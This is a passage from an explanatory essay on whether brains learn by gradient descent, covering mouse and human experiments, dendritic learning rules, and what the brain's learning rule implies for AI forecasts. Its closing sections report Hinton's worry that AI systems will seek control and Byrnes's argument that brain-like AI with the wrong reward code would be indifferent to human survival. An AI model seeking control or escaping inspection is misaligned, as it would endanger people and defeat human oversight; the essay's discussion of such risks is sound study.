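The signals followed the change in the error and not its size, which counts against the idea that the brain runs the textbook version of backpropagation. Suppose the difference between the two groups has to reach 1 and slips from 0.4 to 0.3. Backpropagation would push the helpful neurons upward harder than before, because the difference is now further from its target. In the mice, events in the dendrites of helpful neurons weakened at such moments. Francioni and colleagues say the data could also fit target propagation.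 They don't know whether the signals come from higher areas of the cortex, from chemicals such as dopamine or from local circuits, so there is no evidence yet that errors pass down from layer to layer.

### Looking for gradients in people

*Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues, May 2026) searched human brain recordings for backpropagation more directly. Earlier comparisons had used only a network's activity on the forward pass. This study also ran the backward pass for each picture and tested whether the resulting gradients predicted brain activity. It used eight vision models and two existing sets of recordings. In one, eight people had each viewed about 10,000 scenes in a powerful fMRI scanner, which shows where brain activity occurs. In the other, four other people had viewed 22,500 pictures during magnetoencephalography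 (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and shows when activity occurs.

The gradients predicted brain activity in both sets. To test whether they added anything to the predictions from a layer's activity alone, the researchers compared two regressions of equal size. One used 300 numbers summarising the layer's activity, and the other used 150 for activity and 150 for gradients. The second predicted brain activity better, mainly in the later visual areas and from about half a second after the picture appeared.

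If the brain ran backpropagation, activity in early visual areas should also match the gradients of a network's early layers, and activity in late areas should match those of its late layers. The gradients should appear after the forward activity, starting with the last layer and moving back toward the first.

| | Forward activity | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Areas further from V1 match | later layers (r = 0.35) | earlier layers (r = −0.27) |
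| Timing of the best match | early layers first, late layers last | all layers at once, together with the last forward layer |

Neither prediction about the gradients held. The reversal in space is weak and only just passes the usual test of significance (p = 0.04), so it is safer to conclude only that the expected order was missing. The timing analysis kept one MEG sample every 33 milliseconds, so a fast downward sweep could look simultaneous, although the forward order did show up at that resolution.

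How much this tells us about learning depends on which loss the gradients are computed from. A network's activity depends only on its weights and input, but its gradients also depend on the loss. In the two-weight network at its starting weights, an input of 1 gives a hidden activity of 0.5 whatever the target is, but the hidden unit's error is −0.32 if the target is 1 and +0.08 if the target is 0. Someone who assumed the wrong target would look for the wrong error signal and might miss a real one.

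The brain's loss is unknown, so Raugel and colleagues had to choose one. Their main model, DINOv3, learns without labels by reducing the mismatch between its output and that of a slowly changing copy of itself, and they used that mismatch as the loss. For three networks trained to sort pictures into categories, they used a loss from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, though those networks had never trained on that loss. The similar results across models make it less likely that one odd choice of loss explains the results, but all eight losses could still differ from the brain's.

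The results also depend on the stage of training, and nobody knows which step to compare with an adult's brain. When the researchers trained DINOv3 from scratch, the improvement in predicting brain recordings from adding gradients peaked after about 10,000 steps and then declined, while the match between the recordings and the network's forward activity kept improving.

It is also unclear how much these people were learning. Raugel and colleagues describe the task as passive viewing, though the people in the fMRI scanner had to report whether they had seen each scene before. They may have been memorising scenes, but they had learned to recognise objects decades earlier. If errors are small once someone has learned a skill, they will be hard to detect in recordings made after that.

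The positive result is ambiguous as well. Gradients combine activities in ways that a weighted sum of the activities can't reproduce. With the two-weight network's starting weights and a target of 1, the gradient for the first weight is

(0.2x − 1) × 0.4x = 0.08x² − 0.4x

The hidden activity is 0.5x, so adding the gradient to the regression would improve the prediction for a neuron that responds to x², even if that neuron had nothing to do with errors. The improved prediction in late visual areas may therefore mean only that the brain computes something more complicated than one layer of the network does.

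The negative result doesn't conflict with the mouse experiment. In the mice, neighboring neurons received opposite signals. An fMRI voxel averages over more than a hundred thousand neurons, so such signals would largely cancel out, and neither fMRI nor MEG can distinguish activity in a neuron's dendrites from activity in its cell body. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot resolve the layers of the cortex or learning signals at synapses. Their study is evidence against large, orderly error signals that travel down the visual system after each picture. Their methods probably would not have detected errors carried inside single neurons, as in the dendritic models described earlier.

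### Signs of other rules

The derivation of backpropagation assumes that a neuron adds up its inputs and applies one function, so a single error can be used to adjust all its synapses. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) reviews evidence that in real neurons, a branch of a dendrite can produce its own electrical spike, which may spread only about 30 micrometres. In human neurons, a single branch can detect that exactly one of two inputs is active, a task for which an artificial network needs a hidden layer. When animals learn a movement, new connections can appear in clusters on particular branches.

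Changes confined to one branch are compatible with gradients. If each branch b adds up its own inputs to a total z_b and passes the result through a function g before the cell body combines the branches, the chain rule gives a synapse on that branch the update

Δw = −η δ g′(z_b) x

where δ is the neuron's error and x is the synapse's input. A branch whose slope g′ is near zero would hardly change, while its neighbour changed a great deal. The neuron would still need only one error from outside, because each branch could supply its own slope.

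It is harder to explain why different parts of a neuron would follow different learning rules. In 2025 William Wright, Takaki Komiyama and colleagues reported that they do, after imaging single synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. On basal dendrites, near the cell body, synapses strengthened if they were active when the neuron fired. On apical dendrites, they strengthened if neighbouring synapses were active at the same time. When the researchers stopped the neurons from firing, the basal synapses strengthened less but the apical ones were unaffected.

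The difference between basal and apical synapses may have a physical cause. Hu and colleagues note that when a neuron fires, an impulse also travels back into its dendrites and usually fades with distance, so remote synapses get less information about whether the neuron fired. The difference doesn't fit a single learning rule applied to every synapse. It is consistent with the basal synapses learning the task while the apical ones learn to deliver feedback, though nobody has shown that the apical synapses were learning to do this.

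Learning in the hippocampus, which stores memories of places and events, differs more sharply from gradient descent. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes a form of learning that spans several seconds. Jeffrey Magee, Katie Bittner and colleagues discovered it in place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular spot. A plateau potential, a long-lasting voltage in the dendrites, can turn a silent neuron into a place cell in a single lap of a track. Synapses that were active within a few seconds of the plateau grow stronger, even if they did not help make the neuron fire. A mouse running at 20 centimetres a second covers 40 centimetres in two seconds, so on the next lap the neuron starts to respond well before the mouse reaches the spot where the plateau occurred.

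Raman and O'Leary argue that any successful learner must follow a gradient, but their argument assumes small steps, so it doesn't cover a neuron that acquires a new response all at once. This removes a reason to expect the hippocampus to follow a gradient, but doesn't show that it does something else. A large step can still reduce a loss, though nobody knows what loss the hippocampus would be reducing. The mechanism otherwise resembles ideas from earlier sections, because the synapses must keep some trace of their recent activity and the plateau, which occurs in a particular neuron, could serve as a neuron-specific teaching signal.

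Dopamine is the best-known candidate for a global score. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire more when a reward is better than expected, don't respond to a fully expected reward, and fire less when an expected reward doesn't arrive. These responses look like the prediction errors that TD-Gammon and DQN learned from. If an animal expects a reward of 0.6 and nothing more will follow, the error is +0.4 when it receives 1 and −0.6 when it receives nothing.

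According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, dopamine and similar chemicals reach large groups of neurons, whether or not each one helped. Harnett says this kind of learning works but is inefficient, because all the neurons and synapses get "only one signal". Learning by random nudges has the same disadvantage compared with backpropagation.

A brain could combine dopamine with neuron-specific signals, much as BrainProp multiplies a broadcast reward signal by feedback that differs from neuron to neuron. Francioni and colleagues note that earlier experiments implicated dopamine in learning to control brain-computer interfaces, and they name it as a possible source of the signals they found. In their results, the signal in a dendrite changed sign with the neuron's role and with whether the error was rising or falling. This would be consistent with the brain multiplying a broadcast signal for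 improvement or decline by a separate signal for each neuron's role.

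## Does the networks' success show that brains learn by gradients?

The direct evidence for neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex comes from a single experiment on mice. Many researchers are more confident that brains learn by gradients than this experiment alone would justify, because they also count the success of artificial networks as evidence. They reason that if gradient descent can produce human-level vision and language in a machine, brains may well learn in a similar way.

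### Three versions of the argument

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist who co-wrote the dendrite model described earlier, draws the most cautious conclusion. He argues that backpropagation succeeded because it solves credit assignment, which suggests that credit assignment matters for learning anything difficult, in brains as well as computers. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how the brain assigns credit, since a global score can also do this, though more slowly than backpropagation.

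In their 2020 review, Lillicrap and colleagues argue that evolution would favour circuits that approximate gradients. An animal that learns more from the same experience has an advantage, and the cortex already has plenty of feedback connections that such a circuit could use. Evolution would still have to reach these circuits by small, useful steps. *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines* (2025) studies a kind of plasticity in which neurons change synapses outside the pathway that carries the signal. According to a summary by IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, gradient-like learning emerged in simulations of a simple evolutionary process that never computed a gradient. How strongly evolution would favour such circuits in real animals depends on how much an animal gains by learning faster, which may be little if its inherited wiring already produces most of the behaviour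 it needs.

O'Reilly (2026) makes the boldest version of this argument in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*. O'Reilly argues that a theory of how the cortex learns must pass three tests. Its learning rule must approximate one known to scale to human-level intelligence, known brain circuits must be able to run the rule, and the chemistry of synapses must be able to carry it out. O'Reilly accepts only backpropagation as a rule known to scale that far, and says that "nothing else even comes close". Hebbian learning fails the first test because, in O'Reilly's view, there is no reason to think it can train deep networks.

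O'Reilly is right about backpropagation's record, but that record partly reflects how much more effort has gone into backpropagation than into its rivals. Equilibrium propagation, which also estimates the gradient, nearly matches backpropagation on ImageNet. This result supports O'Reilly's case for gradients but weakens the case for backpropagation itself.

O'Reilly's own theory doesn't need strict backpropagation either. In it, about five times a second, the cortex predicts what will happen and then registers what did. Each neuron's error is the change in its activity between the prediction and the outcome, much as in Hinton's scheme. O'Reilly cites a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues on neurons kept alive outside the body. The researchers made the neurons on both sides of a synapse fire at one rate for 100 milliseconds, then at the same or a different rate for the next 100.

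| First half | Second half | Effect on the synapse | Product of rates, second half minus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per second | 50 per second | Stronger | +1,875 |
| 50 per second | 25 per second | Weaker | −1,875 |
| 25 per second | 25 per second | No net change | 0 |
| 50 per second | 50 per second | No net change | 0 |

A simple Hebbian rule would strengthen the synapse most in the last case, which has the most joint activity. A rule that subtracts the product of the two neurons' firing rates in the first half from their product in the second half gets the direction right in all four cases. This is good evidence that synapses can respond to a change in activity. However, both neurons always changed together, while in Hinton's scheme only the receiving neuron's change in activity represents the error. The experimenters also imposed the firing rates, so the result doesn't show that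 feedback in a living brain produces such changes when a prediction fails.

### Is the claim true by definition?

Richards and Konrad Kording argued in 2023, much as Raman and O'Leary had, that any plasticity that improves performance must relate to a gradient. But this claim applies to every possible learner, so we can't learn anything particular about brains from it, and the success of artificial networks is not evidence for or against it.

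Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, proved a theorem to this effect. The theorem concerns natural gradient descent, which changes the weights by −M⁻¹ times the gradient. The matrix M, called a metric, redefines distance so that a step in one direction can count as longer than an equal step in another. The direction of steepest descent depends on how distance is measured, so changing M changes the path the weights take.

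The proof is short. Let y be the gradient with its sign reversed, and let g be the change that some learning rule makes. If a small change lowers the loss, then y·g is positive, and one can construct

M = y yᵀ / (y·g) + Σ u uᵀ

where the vectors u span all the directions at right angles to g. Multiplying M by g makes the second part vanish and turns the first into y. So Mg = y, which means that g = M⁻¹y, and the rule is natural gradient descent with this metric. Nothing in the proof depends on how the rule found g.

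In the two-weight network from the first section, all three rules below qualify at the starting weights, even the last, which moves the first weight the wrong way. The condition number is the smallest possible ratio of M's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, among the metrics that work. It measures how much one has to distort distance to make the rule's step the steepest one.

| Rule | Direction of change (w₁, w₂) | Angle from steepest descent | Condition number |
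|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | (0.32, 0.40) | 0° | 1 |
| Feedback alignment, b = 0.3 | (0.24, 0.40) | 8° | 1.3 |
| Feedback alignment, b = −0.3 | (−0.24, 0.40) | 70° | 31 |

A random nudge to a billion weights that happens to lower the loss also qualifies, typically with a condition number in the billions. The theorem also covers rules that sometimes raise the loss, provided the loss is lower at the end of some period than at the start. For these rules, Shoji and colleagues replace the loss with its average over the period ahead. That average depends on where the rule will take the weights next, so the rule partly determines the quantity it is supposed to minimise.

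In this broad sense, the claim that brains follow gradients is almost true by definition. It becomes a testable hypothesis only when someone specifies the loss and the metric in advance. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* shows why the metric matters. A 2007 theory predicted how a neuron should adjust the slope and offset of its response curve, treating the two as ordinary coordinates on a plane. A 2013 theory used the same loss but measured distance by how much the neuron's output changes, and it predicted different behaviour.

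With the metric fixed, some learners fail the test. Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, studied networks in which some synapses follow the gradient and others move against it. They were prompted by the variety of plasticity in the brain, where the same local signals can strengthen one synapse and weaken another. Their simplest case is the two-weight network without ReLU. With an input and target of 1, the rule is

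Δw₁ = η w₂ (1 − w₁w₂)  and  Δw₂ = −η w₁ (1 − w₁w₂)

If these changes followed the gradient of a single loss, the effect of w₂ on the change in w₁ would equal the effect of w₁ on the change in w₂. Here the two effects have opposite signs, so the changes are not ordinary gradient descent on any loss.

Yet the reversed rule can learn from some starting weights. If the steps are small, w₁² + w₂² stays constant, so the weights move around a circle. Weights of 2 and 0.4 give an output of 0.8, already close to the target of 1. The output then falls to about −2.1, and the loss rises from 0.02 to 4.7, before the weights reach −0.51 and −1.98, whose product is 1. From 1.5 and −1.5, the reversed rule finds a solution, while gradient descent shrinks both weights to zero and gets stuck there. But from the usual start of 0.5 and 0.4, the circle is too small to reach any solution, and the weights keep oscillating.

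Ninou and colleagues analyzed wide networks without activation functions and found that solutions stayed stable with up to half of the hidden neurons' output synapses following the reversed rule. Reversals in the layer below were tolerable only if the hidden layer was at least about three times as large as the input. Learning in these networks still uses the errors that backpropagation would compute, but reverses the response to some of them. A brain could therefore have neuron-specific errors and still not follow the gradient in the ordinary sense.

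Gradient descent can also predict what a brain will learn without describing how it learns. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* used gradient descent to model how training on objects changes neurons in monkeys. It treats the method as a guide to how a system should adapt to do the task well, and says the method may not match biological learning. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (2023) calls models of this kind normative, because they explain why a change is useful, and distinguishes them from mechanistic models, which explain how it happens.

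### The same ability from different machinery

A network and a brain can acquire the same ability in different ways. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, analyse a common argument in neuroscience. It says that if a model's output correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, the model does what humans do, and that since the output does correlate, the model does what humans do. The argument is valid, but few people would defend its first premise, because very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. A more defensible premise is that if a model works as people do, its output will correlate with theirs. But concluding from this premise and the correlation that the model works as people do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

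Guest and Martin also find that researchers apply the first premise selectively. On adversarial images, networks fail to do what humans do. By the same logic, this should mean that the networks do not correlate with humans, but researchers usually respond by changing the network or its training. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) repeats their example of two clocks, one digital and one analogue, that look identical from outside. Opening the case is one way to tell them apart.

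McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reply that something can exist in many forms and still be worth studying in one of them. Chess can be played with plastic pieces or with coconuts in the sand, but someone working out its rules by watching could still learn a lot from the physical pieces, because those in the front row look alike and move alike. Similarly, a network's internal workings can suggest how a mind does something, even if a brain does it with different parts.

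This is a good defence of looking inside networks, but it doesn't justify inferring from their success that brains learn by gradients. The observer learns the rules from the pieces and their moves, and would learn very little from a list of who won, which is the equivalent of a network's test scores.

In 2022, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that deep networks account for almost none of the findings of psychological experiments on human vision. They also argued that a network can predict brain recordings well while using quite different features of the image from those the brain uses. On this view, a network's accuracy at naming photographs is weak evidence that it sees as people do.

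But the learning rule may not have caused these failures, because the networks also differ from people in their wiring, training images and training goal. For example, larger and more varied training sets reduced the networks' reliance on texture without any change to the learning rule. However, if data and design explain the failures, they must also explain much of the networks' success, which is then weaker evidence about the learning rule.

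### Inherited wiring and scarce data

A foal can stand within hours of birth, far too soon to have learned how by trial and error. Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour likewise comes more from the genome than from learning. If so, evolution is the closest equivalent to training a network from random weights, and an animal's own learning is more like a final adjustment.

The genome is too small to list the brain's finished connections. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and can hold two bits in each, or 6 billion bits in total. Specifying which of 10¹¹ neurons a synapse targets takes about 37 bits, so a list of 10¹⁴ synapses would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times more than the genome can hold. The genome must instead contain compact instructions for growing circuits, and experience has to determine many of the details.

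Those who think brains follow gradients can accept all this. Engineers also design a network before it learns anything. A convolutional network, for example, is built on the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. A brain could inherit a far better design and still learn by following gradients.

The networks' success is weaker evidence that brains learn by gradients because animals inherit some of their abilities. A global score was enough to fine-tune language models that backpropagation had already trained, so if evolution has already shaped most of what an animal's brain can do, the animal may learn the rest with a similarly crude rule.

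The best evidence that people need a powerful learning rule comes from skills too recent to be inherited. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, yet most children learn to read within a few years. But a child learning to read already has a working visual system and a spoken language, so reading too may be closer to fine-tuning than to learning from scratch.

People also need far less data. The forum post *Brains and backprop* says that the brain learns from several orders of magnitude fewer examples than it has parameters, using about as much power as a laptop. The brain may need less data because it has a better learning rule than backpropagation, but, as with the BabyLM results, the reason could also be a better starting point or richer experience. Its low power use reflects its hardware more than its learning rule.

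Scarce data is a stronger objection to learning from a global score than to learning from neuron-specific errors. A learner with few experiences has to learn as much as possible from each one, and a single score gives each neuron very little information about how to change. Scarce data does count against backpropagation as engineers use it, with many small steps and repeated passes over the same examples.

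A personal essay, *Brains don't backprop*, makes a related argument about forgetting. People can practise multiplication indefinitely without getting worse at addition, while engineers have to watch a network and stop its training before it loses other skills. The essay proposes that brains instead try random changes and keep the useful ones when a burst of dopamine arrives. However, in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, random changes generally caused more forgetting than training with a backward pass did, so they don't explain people's resistance to forgetting.

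### How far should success move belief?

A successful prediction can make a hypothesis more probable, even though affirming the consequent is a fallacy in deductive logic. Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of a hypothesis is its prior probability multiplied by the chance of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, divided by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses.

We can apply it here by imagining a researcher in 2011, just before AlexNet, who divides the possibilities into four. The evidence is that networks trained by backpropagation later reach human level on well-known tests. The numbers are made up for illustration, and "gradients" has its stricter meaning, in which the loss and metric are fixed in advance.

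| How the brain mainly learns | Belief before | Chance of the networks' success | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| By backpropagation itself | 2% | 90% | 3% |
| By gradients, with neuron-specific errors found another way | 28% | 80% | 41% |
| By gradients, from a global score alone | 30% | 50% | 27% |
| Without following gradients | 40% | 40% | 29% |

The chances in the third column are based on the following reasoning. If brains reach human ability with neuron-specific errors, then machines with exact errors probably can too, given enough data and computing power. If brains reach it with only a global score, they probably rely more on inherited wiring, so a network starting from random weights is less certain to catch up. If brains don't follow gradients at all, human ability might depend on a principle that engineers had not found. But backpropagation could still have worked, just as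 aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so the chance is well above zero.

Adding up the rows gives the probability of each of the three claims. The table also includes two other researchers, a sceptic and an enthusiast, who start from the same beliefs. The sceptic thinks the networks' success was equally likely however brains learn. The enthusiast thinks the networks would have had only a 20% chance of succeeding if brains learned from a global score, and a 5% chance if brains didn't follow gradients.

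| Claim | Before | Sceptic | Middle | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brain follows gradients | 60% | 60% | 71% | 94% |
| It uses neuron-specific errors to do so | 30% | 30% | 44% | 75% |
| It runs backpropagation itself | 2% | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Belief in the first two claims depends heavily on the chances one assigns, and people can reasonably disagree about those. The networks' success adds little support for the third claim, that the brain runs backpropagation, because it fits other ways of computing neuron-specific errors nearly as well. Even if success had been impossible under the last two hypotheses, the probability of the third claim would have risen only to about 7%. Someone who began with a higher probability would end with a higher one, but the biological objections are a good reason to start low.

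Once backpropagation had worked on photographs, its success at games and language was less surprising under every hypothesis, so each later success should count for less as evidence. Applying the middle researcher's chances three times, as if the successes were separate pieces of evidence, would raise belief in neuron-specific errors to 71%, which is too high.

Direct evidence can change a researcher's estimate much more. If a result like the one in mice were four times as likely with neuron-specific errors as without them, that result alone would raise the middle researcher's estimate from 44% to about 76%.

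### Natural selection and physical systems

If success were good evidence of neuron-specific errors, it should be so for other successful learners as well. The most successful is natural selection, which produced the eye and the brain. It resembles evolution strategies, which took their name from it. Offspring vary at random, some leave more descendants than others, and the average of the population moves towards the traits of those that do. In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande gave an equation for the change in average traits z̄ over one generation:

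Δz̄ = G ∇ ln w̄

Here w̄ is the population's average fitness, ∇ ln w̄ is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the average traits, and G describes how much inherited variation each trait has and how traits vary together. The equation has the form of natural gradient descent, with G in place of M⁻¹, except that it goes uphill.

Suppose the inherited variance in a bird's beak is 4 for length and 1 for depth, the two vary independently, and the gradient is 0.1 for length and 0.2 for depth. The average length then changes by 0.4 and the average depth by 0.2. Length changes twice as much, although depth matters twice as much for fitness, because length has four times the inherited variance.

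Selection doesn't always make a population fitter. Male side-blotched lizards have three types of throat colour, and each type outcompetes one of the others for mates and loses to the third. When one colour becomes common, the colour that beats it spreads, so the population can cycle through the three colours without becoming any fitter. The weights in curl descent can cycle in the same way. Chance also moves small populations in directions that selection doesn't favour.

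When natural selection does raise fitness, it uses one score for the whole animal, its number of descendants. That score doesn't show which genes helped, and no error signal travels back to each gene. Yet over about 500 million years, this process turned the earliest vertebrates into animals that can talk and do mathematics. Human-level ability can therefore arise from a learner that gets no separate error signal for each component, so O'Reilly's claim must be about speed, not about what is possible in principle. Selection tests each set of genes over a lifetime, with many animals tested at once, while a brain has only one lifetime to learn.

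A physical system can follow a gradient without learning. Shoji and colleagues include stable linear systems among their examples of natural gradient descent, and a cooling cup of tea is approximately one. If x is the difference between the tea's temperature and the room's, then x changes at the rate −kx, which is exactly gradient descent on ½kx². But the tea isn't getting better at anything. The theorem applies to any quantity that falls, so following a gradient is relevant to learning only if the quantity measures performance on a task.

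Some physical systems meet that condition. In 2022 Sam Dillavou and colleagues demonstrated a network of adjustable resistors that learned simple tasks without a central processor. Its learning rule resembles equilibrium propagation. Each resistor compares the voltage across it when the network runs freely with the voltage when the output is nudged towards the target.

Two resistors in a row are enough to show how it works. One end is at 1 volt, the other at 0, and the output is the voltage at the point between them. If the two conduct equally well, the output is 0.5. Suppose the target is 0.6 and a nudge raises the output to 0.51. Each resistor changes its conductance in proportion to

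(free voltage across it)² − (nudged voltage across it)²

For the upper resistor this is 0.5² − 0.49² = +0.0099, and for the lower one it is 0.5² − 0.51² = −0.0101. The upper resistor's conductance therefore rises and the lower one's falls, which raises the output. The two changes are almost equal and opposite, in line with the gradient. Multiplying them by ten and adding them to starting conductances of 1 brings the output to 0.55.

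Each resistor gets its own teaching signal because the effect of the nudge spreads through the network by the laws of electricity. Nothing computes a derivative or sends errors along a separate path. This makes it easier to believe that a brain could produce neuron-specific errors without dedicated wiring. However, people designed the resistors' rule and supplied the targets, so the device is not evidence that such learning arises without a designer.

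## Would knowing the brain's learning rule change what we expect of AI?

*Brains and backprop*, an early 2018 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, treats the brain's learning rule as a clue to how soon machines will match people. At the time, people still outdid deep networks at many things, such as playing football. The networks may have needed only more computing power and better engineering, or they may have lacked an idea that evolution had found and researchers had not, which the post calls a "secret sauce". The post proposes that neuroscientists could settle which explanation is right by finding out whether the brain runs backpropagation.

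If the brain doesn't use backpropagation, the reason matters, because evolution might have been unable to produce it even if it works well. Similarly, wheels might help an animal get around, but it is hard to see how evolution could have produced them in small, useful steps.

| Backpropagation in brains | Implication for AI |
|---|---|
| Cells could not do it | Unclear |
| Cells could do it, but evolution could hardly have got there | Unclear |
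| Evolution could have got there, but brains do something else | An idea is missing, and human-level AI is far off |
| Brains do it | Probably nothing is missing, and human-level AI is near |

### Testing the premises

The third row rests on the assumption that evolution produces the best method available to it, but the result is often worse than that. In the human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit, a flaw the octopus eye doesn't have. The best method also depends on the learner's circumstances. An animal has one lifetime of experience and a brain that runs on about 20 watts, while an AI company has trillions of words and a data centre.

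The last row assumes that the learning rule matters most. One commenter objected that inborn knowledge, such as a head start on grammar, may matter more. In that case, AI could still lack something important even if brains run backpropagation.

Another commenter pointed out that what matters is whether brains use gradient descent, since backpropagation is only one way to get a gradient. The post's author agreed, and this changes the table a good deal. Suppose the cortex computes neuron-specific errors by something like equilibrium propagation. That brain would fall in the third row, where the prediction is a long wait, even though its learning would barely differ from backpropagation.

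The argument also rests on an unstated premise that AI has to learn as brains do. The brain proves that at least one route to human ability exists, but there may be others. In 2018 nobody knew how far backpropagation would go, so it was reasonable to look to the brain for hints. By late 2026 there was direct evidence of how far backpropagation could go, including a language model's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis.

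The more strongly the models' own record suggests that existing methods are enough, the less the brain's learning rule should change our forecast. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that in 2018 someone gave existing methods a 70% chance of reaching human level if brains run backpropagation, and 30% if they don't. The two figures differ by 40 percentage points. If the models' record since then is five times as likely when existing methods are enough as when they aren't, the figures rise to 92% and 68% by Bayes' rule, a difference of 24 points. If it is twenty times as likely, they rise to 98% and 90%, a difference of 8 points.

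At least one well-known forecaster has changed his expectations of AI without any discovery about the brain. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that models lacked key abilities and expected true human-level AI in "the next decade or two". In November 2026, he announced that he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's progress in mathematics.

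### Hinton's opposite conclusion

Geoffrey Hinton had long assumed that making artificial networks more like the brain would make them better. In early 2023 he came to think that backpropagation might be a better learning rule than the brain's. If it is, brains have had to make do with a worse rule, and the third row of the table is backwards.

One of Hinton's reasons was that GPT-4 stored far more facts than any one person, even though he put the largest language models of the time at a trillion connections at most and a person's brain has about 100 trillion. This suggested that backpropagation packs more knowledge into each connection than the brain does.

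The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 38 per weight. A brain has far more synapses than seconds of experience. A language model therefore has to store a great deal of experience in few connections, while a brain has to learn as much as it can from little experience. Hinton's comparison is good evidence that backpropagation is good at storing a lot of experience in few connections. It isn't evidence that backpropagation learns more from each example than the brain does, and small language models trained on about as many words as a child encounters suggest that it doesn't. The comparison also leaves out what people know about moving and handling things, and a synapse may store more than a single weight does.

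Hinton's other reason was that identical copies of a network can pool what they learn. For example, suppose two copies of the two-weight network both have weights of 0.5 and 0.4. One is trained on an input of 1 and the other on an input of 2, each with a target of 1.

| | Gradient for w₁ | Gradient for w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Copy that saw input 1 | −0.32 | −0.40 |
| Copy that saw input 2 | −0.48 | −0.60 |
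| Average, applied to both | −0.40 | −0.50 |

Both copies make the averaged change, so each learns from an example it never saw, and they stay identical. Thousands of copies can do the same. People can't share what they learn this way because no two brains are wired alike, so a change that helps one would be useless in another. They have to pass on knowledge in words, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries only about 100 bits.

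The ability of copies to pool their results comes from digital hardware more than from backpropagation. Copies trained with evolution strategies can do it too, and so could copies of a program that used the brain's learning rule.

The comparison led Hinton to abandon his view that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. In May 2023 he left Google so he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He worries that systems able to share knowledge this way will soon outstrip people, and that they will seek control because it helps with almost any goal. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within three decades at 10% to 20%.

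### Byrnes and brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks the brain's method is the better one and expects someone to discover it. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that the cortex is a roughly uniform learning system that starts out random. The same system learns to see, talk and build rockets, and its design has to fit in the genome, so its central idea should be fairly simple. Byrnes guesses that a program based on it could train from scratch on about one gaming graphics card. He thinks researchers might need 30 person-years or less, and at most about two years, to get the method from seeming irrelevant to far exceeding human ability. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) still describes the brain's algorithm as more powerful than language models.

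This case depends less on the learning rule than it seems to. Byrnes mainly contrasts imitating human text, which he sees as the source of language models' power, with learning from reward while planning ahead. Backpropagation can train either kind of system. It trained AlphaZero, which Byrnes uses as an analogy for a learner that learns from scratch. Most of his argument would therefore still hold if backpropagation were found in the cortex.

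Byrnes gives the example of deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language and created one. He says a language model trained without any grammatical text would never do so. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replied by citing a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which networks that had to cooperate in a simulated world invented symbols with consistent meanings. Those networks also learned by backpropagation, but with a different goal from a language model's. Their symbols were far simpler than a sign language.

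Byrnes explains the safety problem in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. A brain-like AI would have a reward function, code that determines what counts as good for it, as pain and hunger do for people. Byrnes traces human kindness to such innate drives, based in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and says that nobody knows how to write the equivalent in code. With the wrong code, the system would be indifferent to whether people live or die. Language models often follow instructions sensibly because they imitate people, and Byrnes expects a brain-like system to lack that protection. It would also keep learning as it ran, so the results of any inspection of its inner workings would soon be out of date.

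Some commenters are more hopeful because a system that really was like a brain might be kind for the same reasons people are. Byrnes agrees that brains show a solution exists, and he studies human social instincts to find it. He and these commenters disagree about whether anyone will find it in time. Another commenter objected that language models now learn from reward as well as by imitation. That makes Byrnes's distinction between the two kinds of AI less clear, but it also suggests that some of the dangers he describes could apply to language models.

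Byrnes's forecast of a sudden leap is the weakest part of his argument, because backpropagation needed decades and many engineering fixes before it worked well in deep networks. He replies that a brain-like method would need much less data and computing power, and that neuroscientists have already published the details needed to fix any problems, but nobody can check this until the method exists.

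The Riemann hypothesis has also become an awkward example for Byrnes. In 2025 he used it to show that an important idea can stay undiscovered however much money is offered for it. He also classed language models with search engines, as useful tools that would not become researchers themselves. The next year a mathematician proved the hypothesis with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician credits the model with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He still guided the search, so the proof doesn't show that a model could have done it alone. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), recorded months before the proof, Byrnes said he was somewhat surprised by how powerful language models had become. He maintained that they could not keep building new concepts on top of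 one another as humanity has.

Even if Byrnes is right that AI needs a new approach, the wait could be short. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. If the last big advance came t years ago, the chance of another within T years is

T / (t + T)

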